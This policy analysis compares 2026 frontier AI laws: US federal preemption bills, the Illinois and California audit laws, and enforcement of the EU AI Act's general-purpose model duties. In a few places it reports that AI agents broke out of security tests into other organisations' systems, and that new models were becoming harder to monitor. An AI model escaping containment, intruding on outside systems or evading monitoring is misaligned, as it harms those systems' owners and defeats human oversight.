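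The bill would require two levels of outside checking. Every developer above the $1 billion threshold would need a yearly audit to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. These organisations would report to the government at least every six months and could see unredacted records.

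Assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill therefore defines the standard they apply, whereas New York's first bill left "unreasonable risk" undefined. Under this standard, a large enough promised benefit could justify a serious risk, and the bill doesn't say how to weigh the two. A developer would have 14 days to say what it had done or planned to do about the assessor's recommendations. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to carry them out, but Commerce Department rules could.

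Section 8 adds the consequence that Bullock had found missing in June, at least for emergencies. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including its in-house use, if the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, before making the full finding. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on fresh findings. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

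The same section would limit the executive branch, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, although officials could still cite other grounds. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock had called for legislation so that companies would know the rules and could contest such decisions. The July bill would give them both clear rules and a way to contest decisions made under it.

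Some critics of the June draft changed their minds. In a press release republished by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had been concerned about that draft, called the revised bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, crediting its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions".

### The Senate draft and the White House Accord

In September three senators were negotiating a bill of their own: Cruz, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays terms that Reuters learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the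 decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests, and they had not published a text.

| Point | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate draft (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically regulate how developers build models | Duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | State AI laws, scope unpublished |
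| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date | Unpublished |
| Who has the main duties | Developers earning over $500 million a year | Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and over $50 million in revenue over three years | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Outside checking | Licensed auditors every six months | Yearly audits; licensed assessors for the very largest | In dispute |
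| Power over a model | None in the provisions Bullock lists | Suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Power to block some releases |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report breaches of federal law | No clause | Unpublished |

A duty of care could be stricter than anything in the House bill, because it would cover what a developer builds as well as what it documents and has checked. It would also be harder to apply, since a court or agency would have to decide how much care was enough. SB 1047 included a similar duty in 2024, when opponents told California that the federal government should handle the problem. Two years later, senators of both parties were discussing a duty of care as one condition for removing state laws.

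On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, carries no fines and displaces no state law. Like the House bills, it includes an outside auditor, but it lacks their licensing, access rights and penalties, which would give the auditor's findings consequences. It is by far the cheapest of these arrangements for companies and the least threatening to the states, unless Congress accepts it as a reason to do nothing more.

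### One national rule or many

The usual argument for a single rule is cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade association CCIA, says that inconsistent requirements burden small businesses most and may lead some services to leave states where compliance is too hard. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which became law, and estimates federal savings from preemption at $600 billion, based on its own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored both House proposals, said that America should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*.

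These arguments fit AI law in general better than they fit frontier models. CCIA's count includes every kind of AI bill. In July there were three laws of the kind section 9(b) targets, and Bullock describes their transparency rules as substantially identical. None of them burdens a small business that hasn't trained a frontier model. If strict rules on American developers would help China, federal rules would help it as much as state rules, yet Houchin co-sponsored a bill with tougher duties than California's. Her position makes sense only as an objection to rules that differ between states, so it gives no reason to make a single federal rule weak.

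A better case for national rules is that states lack the means to enforce demanding ones. Bullock points out that xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, because California has no realistic way to require a better one. Illinois lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, and he expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. Companies would also pay their auditors under the federal bills, but a federal agency could set auditing standards and revoke a careless auditor's licence. Catastrophes also cross state lines, and the federal government holds classified knowledge about weapons. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should deal with such catastrophic risks.

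The states argue that Congress has already had the chance to legislate. Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy, and the federal bills do borrow heavily from SB 53. He also objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the FRONTIER Act's preemption would have no expiry date. Bullock shares this worry, although he makes the case for federal capacity. He argues that because federal laws have proved so much harder to pass than state ones, broad preemption could leave a 2026 framework governing models far more capable than today's. Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal law.

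The federal government could therefore take on licensing, classified testing and emergency orders while still letting states add rules in other areas. Companies would then lose the certainty they want from preemption. They probably would not accept the federal duties without preemption, because its supporters had offered those duties largely to get it.

### After the November elections

The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, along with six more governorships (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but that doesn't show what they wanted Congress to do about preemption.

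On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version in which section 9(b) sets a minimum standard. States could keep more protective laws, but the federal law would override weaker ones. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes.

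The timing suggests that the change of majority mattered more than any new evidence about competitiveness. Safety groups and state lawmakers had been demanding more leeway for the states since June, and Trahan had already narrowed the clause in July. She moved to a federal floor only when she no longer needed a Republican partner to get a bill through the next House.

A floor would raise the legal question of whether a state law is "more protective", which a ceiling mostly avoids. SB 53 has a looser reporting deadline than the July bill but includes whistleblower protections that the July bill lacks. If a court compared each provision separately, California would keep its whistleblower protections but lose its reporting deadline. If the court compared whole laws, it would have to decide which difference mattered more. The outline's usefulness to states depends on which comparison applies,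 and Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. Neither the July bill nor the Senate draft has become law, and any bill that Congress has not passed when the new session opens in January must start again. Even with the new majorities, Democrats will then still lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate on most bills and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto. At a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, while Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would go far. Frontier developers remain subject to the state laws until Congress acts.

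## The 2026 state laws on outside audits: Illinois and California

Scott Wiener removed independent audits from California's SB 53 in September 2025. Illinois became the first state to require them when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act requires the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. In September 2026, California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

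### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes most of its provisions from the earlier California and New York laws. It repeats California's compute threshold, its $500 million revenue threshold for most duties, its ten framework topics and its whistleblower protections. It follows New York in setting a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, charging large developers for the cost of supervising them, and fining them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. On these points, Illinois took the stricter version wherever the two laws differed, but it copied their narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

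The audit is the main addition. The auditor must check whether a large developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which covers the developer's safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of in-house risks and the truth of its statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor need not check them directly.

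The auditor compares what a developer does with what it has promised, but does not decide whether the promises are good enough. If a developer's framework commits it to testing every model for help with biological weapons before release, and it skips the test once, the auditor should report a deviation. If the developer had never promised the test, there might be no deviation to report, even if skipping it was unwise. A developer with a cursory framework could therefore pass its audit more easily than one with an ambitious framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, licensed assessors would judge the framework itself, but only at the very largest developers.

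In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess there the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the authority to do the job.

Illinois does not license auditors, so each developer chooses its own. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules stop a developer from paying for a favourable report, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

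The Act entitles the auditor to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, redacted where necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Unlike SB 1047, the Act does not expressly entitle the attorney general to see the unredacted report.

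A developer that skips the audit faces the same fines as for other violations. It does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but breaking its own framework is a separate violation, so a critical report could help the attorney general build a case. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, but people keep their rights under other laws. If a federal law later requires equivalent audits and incident reports, a developer may comply with that law instead.

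The Illinois Act takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). By then, California's framework duty will have been in force for two years.

### Support and opposition in Illinois

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110–0 on 27 May 2026, a week after the Senate approved it 52–5. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout.

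OpenAI's support is more surprising because it opposed SB 1047 in 2024, which also required yearly audits. But SB 315 has neither SB 1047's duty of reasonable care nor its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and its fines are much smaller. OpenAI may have changed its mind about audits or objected mainly to the duties that Illinois left out.

Anthropic had become more willing to accept binding rules. In 2024 it expected the law to eventually require outside testing, but thought governments and companies should experiment with it first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "more serious and binding regulation", including compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and a power to block unsafe models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Under Anthropic's proposal, which went further than the Illinois law,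 evaluators would have access to the models themselves and would publish any disagreement with the developer's risk assessment.

The trade association TechNet opposed the audit requirement. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that Illinois would make private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear guidance. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting companies could do the audits. TechNet was right that auditors would have few established standards to apply. But Illinois mainly requires them to check whether a company kept specific promises, and the lack of standards matters less for that than for judging whether a model is safe.

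The legislators kept the audits but made some parts of the bill stricter and others looser. They responded to Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency, Anthropic and the advocacy group Secure AI by clarifying who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information. They also moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens could not sue under the Act.

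The competitiveness argument played little visible part in the Illinois debate. TechNet's reported objection was about standards and did not include a claim that developers would leave. That claim would have been hard to defend when two of the leading developers supported the bill. Illinois also had less to lose from relocation than California, where many of the leading AI companies are based. A developer that withdrew its models from California, New York and Illinois to escape their laws would have given up a large market. Lawmakers estimated that the three states together made up about 40% of the American AI market, with about 20% of the population, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

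### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set approval criteria covering expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, whose members include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

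The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, has firmer rules, but they apply to auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or carrying out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. Their reports must give the results, suggest remedies where appropriate, and disclose any important gaps in the information the company provided. Auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, during the previous year, had a major role at the company in the subject being audited. The agency can remove auditors from the register for breaking the rules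 and refer cases to the attorney general.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows several changes between earlier versions of the bill and the final law. The register was originally due to open in 2027. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later may still hesitate to criticise it.

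Another change extended the law to audits that companies commission voluntarily. The earlier version covered only audits that a state statute required, and in July 2026 California had no such statute for AI. The change closes this gap, but it could shrink the supply of auditors if small research groups decide that registration is not worth the trouble. Licensed accountants can avoid some of the new rules by following their profession's own standards, which may give the big accounting firms an advantage.

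### Legal protection for audited companies

The first version of SB 813 could have loosened the law for developers. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, private bodies would have certified AI systems, and a developer sued over harm from a certified system would have had a rebuttable presumption in its favour. This means the court would have started from the developer's position, and the injured person would have had to disprove it. The developer might have paid the private body that certified its system.

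The protection shrank as McNerney rewrote the bill.

| Version | Who oversees the verification organisations | What the organisations do | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Department of Justice | Certify AI systems | Presumption in the developer's favour |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Certify AI models and applications, and withdraw certificates | None listed |
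| June 2026 | A seven-member commission, which also writes safety standards | Assess whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum | None listed |
| September 2026, enacted | Government Operations Agency | Assess the risks of AI systems | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The last entry in the table comes from amendments that the Assembly committee proposed in July. Under the enacted text, the fact that a company underwent an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can cite the audit as evidence that it was careful, but it can still lose. The clause does not require the developer to have passed the audit, so an injured person could also cite it if the auditor had warned of the fault that caused the harm. Courts might well have considered such evidence without the clause. The clause does not change SB 53's fines.

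Groups that rarely agree had opposed the earlier certification scheme. In January, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed the bill's supporters as its sponsor, Fathom, and 21 individuals. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, but also the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies on behalf of injured people. By July, the bill no longer included certification, and neither the Electronic Frontier Foundation nor Consumer Attorneys of California was listed as an opponent. Several safety and privacy groups now supported the bill, and Encode and the Secure AI Project would support it if McNerney amended it.

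Business groups still objected. The Chamber of Commerce wrote that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as healthcare and transport, and that the bill did not say whether those standards would be advisory or binding. TechNet complained of a patchwork of state measures, pointing to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. It had earlier warned of "uncertainty" in a "still-nascent industry", the closest these published objections came to the competitiveness argument. None predicted that companies would leave California. The business groups won much of what they wanted, since the final law has no commission and requires its agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable.

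### Why only Illinois required audits

In 2026 AI agents from leading developers broke out of security tests and into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents cannot have caused the Illinois law, because Pritzker signed SB 315 before the first disclosures in July. At the signing, Didech cited earlier events, including a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public.

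The incidents could have influenced California, where Newsom signed the bills two months later. MLex (2026) connected the new laws with the discovery that companies' own agents could surprise them, writing that policymakers "increasingly don't want companies grading themselves". SB 813 passed the Senate 31–7 in January, and its final version passed 37–0 on 30 August. But the final version had dropped the commission that business groups disliked, so senators may have been responding to a milder bill as well as to the news. Both bills dated from 2025, and legislators kept audits voluntary even after the incidents.

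The two companies' support probably made SB 315 easier to pass, because TechNet was opposing a duty that two of the affected developers were willing to accept. That support cannot explain the difference between the states, because the same companies operate in California. The Assembly committee there noted in July that industry increasingly favoured independent evaluation, but California still did not require it.

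Public opinion is harder to assess. The near-unanimous votes in Illinois could reflect public worry about AI or the lack of much organised opposition to the bill. In California, parents' and privacy groups wrote in support of SB 813, but the committee's analysis cites no survey on audits.

Existing laws in California and New York better explain Illinois's law. Developers were already writing frameworks for California and preparing to report incidents within 72 hours in New York, so Illinois legislators could focus on adding one important requirement, outside audits. Some in the industry had treated California's law as the upper limit for New York's, but OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the extra requirement in Illinois.

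The Illinois law may give Californians some of the outside auditing that their own legislature cut. A developer is likely to use the same safety framework for a model in both states. When an auditor checks that framework for Illinois, the published findings will also show whether the company is keeping the promises that SB 53 requires it to make. This would be a California effect in which the stricter rule comes from a smaller state. However, no audit is due before 2028, and redactions could remove much of the useful detail.

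For California, the best-supported explanation is that legislators doubted whether competent auditors existed. The Assembly committee found that audit clauses had disappeared from at least four bills in 2025, including SB 53 and bills on chatbots and health systems. As a possible explanation, it cited a letter in which the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and asked for certified, accountable auditors. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and what standards auditors should apply. SB 813 and AB 1405 directly address that obstacle.

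Doubts about whether auditors will be ready can justify a delay, but they do not explain why California set no date for audits. Illinois expects auditors to be ready in 2028, a year before California's register opens, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex that California was building the infrastructure for future requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Once the register is open, a shortage of qualified auditors will be a much weaker reason for leaving audits out of SB 53.

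## The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models, from the 2023 negotiations to enforcement

The EU regulates frontier developers through the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. These duties took effect in August 2025, five months before California's SB 53, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how developers can comply. In 2023, three EU governments tried to keep binding duties for these models out of the Act, and companies later pressed for changes to the code.

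### Codes of conduct instead of duties

After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose AI models to the Commission's 2021 draft. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, the French, German and Italian governments opposed these duties. Their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Signing a code would have been voluntary, but the code would have bound the companies that signed, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains. Developers would have published a technical sheet on each model with its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose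 rules on foundation models*.

The three governments wanted to protect European developers such as Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which were building their own models and had pressed for lighter rules. But a duty on every model sold in the EU also binds American developers, so they gain no advantage simply from being foreign. The case for lighter rules is stronger for small companies, because the fixed cost of testing and paperwork takes a larger share of their revenue.

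The governments also argued that the Act should regulate the uses of general-purpose AI, not the models. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, later defended rules for models by comparing the models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle that contains it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may be unable to find or repair a fault in the model.

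AI experts warned the German government on 28 November that leaving general-purpose models out of the Act would make it a historic failure. In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all these models and heavier ones for the most capable. The three governments had lost on the main point, but the result resembled their proposal in two ways: a code became the usual way to show compliance, and the Commission could not fine developers until a year after the duties began. The heavier duties also did not apply to most European developers, whose models were smaller. The competitiveness argument openly shaped the position of the EU's three largest economies, but it changed the Act much less than they wanted.

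### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 requires developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Developers of open-source models can avoid some of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

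Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, "without undue delay"
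- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, so its developer would have these duties in the EU, though the model would fall well below SB 53's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a capable model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Unlike the American state laws, the Act has no revenue test for its main duties, so a start-up with no sales can have all of them.

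Article 55 does not define how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act left those details to the code of practice, so companies had a second chance to argue for lighter rules.

### The code of practice, draft by draft

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety commitments, which apply only to models with systemic risk.

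| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of systemic risks | Six risks for every developer | A compulsory list and a further optional one | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Narrower |
| Outside evaluation | "Sufficient" independent testing before release | Outside assessment in specified cases | Outside evaluation, with two main exceptions | Clearer, with defined exceptions |
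| Publication | Safety framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, or similar documents | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Weaker |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents and near-misses, no fixed deadline | Serious incidents; near-misses encouraged | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Stronger on deadlines, weaker on near-misses |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks that developers should treat as systemic: offensive hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over models; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Hugging Face objected in *EU AI Act* that the draft gave too much weight to remote and speculative risks, and that relying on large developers' definitions excluded smaller organisations.

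The March draft did nearly the opposite. It kept weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation on the compulsory list, made discrimination optional and treated automated AI research as part of loss of control. The final code names the same four risks but also requires developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The change weakened protection against discrimination most and removed much less from the code's treatment of catastrophic risk, the main subject of the American frontier laws.

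**Outside evaluation.** The November draft required sufficient independent testing before release without defining "sufficient". It also raised the question of how to deal with an immature evaluation industry. California's legislators later faced much the same problem with auditors. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by the same group of experts, specified when developers needed an outside assessment and let them explain why they could not obtain one. Developers could also disagree with an assessor's recommendations.

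The final code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is similarly safe to an existing one or the developer cannot find anyone suitable after a proper search. This duty is more definite than the November wording because a developer must show that an exception applies. The second exception could still excuse many developers if qualified evaluators remain scarce.

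The code also became clearer about testing after release. The November draft suggested that developers could promise not to retaliate against legitimate researchers. The December draft turned this into a safe harbour for researchers who follow agreed rules. It also suggested giving them access within 30 days of a request and letting them publish findings after 60 days' notice. The experts noted that few people had objected to this provision. The safe harbour remained in the final code.

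**Publication of safety documents.** In November the experts wanted developers to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with redactions for dangerous details and some commercial secrets. The December draft also accepted similar documents, such as the system cards many companies already publish, and proposed deadlines of 15 working days for a framework and five days for a model report. The final code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers make that judgment first, so the public has a much weaker claim to the documents than the experts proposed in November.

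The AI Office still receives the detailed reports, but companies also won changes to what they must send and when. The November draft would have required companies to send the office the same report they used for their own decision, before they made it. Companies feared that sending reports early would amount to seeking approval, so the December draft made the reports due by the day of release. The experts also dropped the requirement that the reports be identical, after some respondents warned that it could lead companies' lawyers to restrict staff research on risks. That concern was reasonable, but the change makes it easier for a company to give the regulator a more favourable account than the one its managers read.

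**Incident reporting.** The November draft covered near-misses as well as serious incidents, but it left open what counted as serious. In December the experts adopted the Act's definition for AI systems, which includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. They asked developers to concentrate on the kinds that are easier to detect, which did not include breaches of fundamental rights. They also encouraged developers to report near-misses instead of requiring it. The experts said this fixed an inconsistency between two passages, but requiring near-miss reports in both would also have fixed it.

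The final code replaced general promises to report promptly with deadlines. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the infrastructure deadline applies even if a developer only reasonably suspects its model was the cause. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks and does not require an injury, so it fits the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face better than SB 53's definition does.

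### Who wanted changes and who signed

The December draft attributes many of its changes to feedback, which is unusually direct evidence of why they were made. Companies had complained that reporting was burdensome, that there was no standard way to estimate computing power, and that they appeared to need approval before release. The draft's explanations mention no threats to leave Europe or withhold investment. The recorded objections support an explanation based on compliance costs and unclear drafting better than one based on a race to the bottom, although companies may have made other arguments in private.

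The US government joined in later, in April 2025, when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code. The letter cannot explain the loss of the near-miss duty or the later reporting date, because both changes were already in the December draft, before Donald Trump returned to office. The main cut to the risk list also came before the letter. American pressure could have influenced changes after March, such as the weaker publication duty, but there is no published demand with a matching concession to show that it did.

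OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Mistral did so although the French government had tried to spare it binding rules in 2023. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act in some other way and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For example, xAI has to show that it meets the copyright and transparency duties without using the code's chapters on them. Following the code is not conclusive proof that a signatory complies with the Act, but under Article 101, the Commission must take a developer's code commitments into account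 when it sets a fine.

Article 55 of the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation but does not specify that outsiders must do it, although Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has described the use of outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation of the Act. The code's safety chapter contains a more definite duty to use outside evaluators. Meta could therefore argue that its own staff can carry out adequate tests, while a company that signed the safety chapter would break its commitments if it relied on its own staff without a valid exception.

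### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026. The 2026 law that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems left these powers in place. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it conduct its own evaluation of a model. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it from the EU market. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

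Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and is 15% of turnover for a start-up with €100 million. California's SB 53, by comparison, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. To impose a fine under Article 101, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, but it need not prove that anyone was harmed. It can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

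The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions about compliance, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It held such discussions with developers for a year before it gained its new powers, and planned to use formal measures where discussions were not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the office asked advanced developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or taken part in the informal discussions. Arab48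 reports that the office contacted Chinese companies, among others.

In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself, which would make it less dependent on the companies' own test results.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act covers the summer's incidents. One possible reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That could exclude an attack by an unreleased model during a test, even though Article 55 covers risks from the development of a regulated model. The exclusion would be much harder to invoke if the company had already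 released the model in Europe. Coverage may therefore differ between incidents, and no court has ruled on the question.

On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The new questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

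Virkkunen said a formal investigation was possible, but the Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer by early December. It may still have years to do so. Under draft procedural rules, each of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### A hollowed-out code or the most demanding regime

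The claim that lobbying hollowed out the code is strongest on publication. A duty to publish redacted documents became a conditional duty to publish summaries, so the public lost a proposed way to check companies' claims. Near-misses also matter because a regulator can learn from them before anyone is hurt. But on outside evaluation and incident deadlines, the final code gives the AI Office more definite commitments to enforce than the November draft did. That draft was deliberately incomplete and never bound anyone, so the changes did not remove any existing protection.

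Of the frontier AI laws compared here, the EU's currently requires the most of developers. It has a lower compute threshold than the state laws and does not exempt developers with low revenue. California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, while Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires them to reduce systemic risks and secure their models. The European Commission can inspect a model or order its withdrawal, but SB 53 does not give California these powers. Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028.

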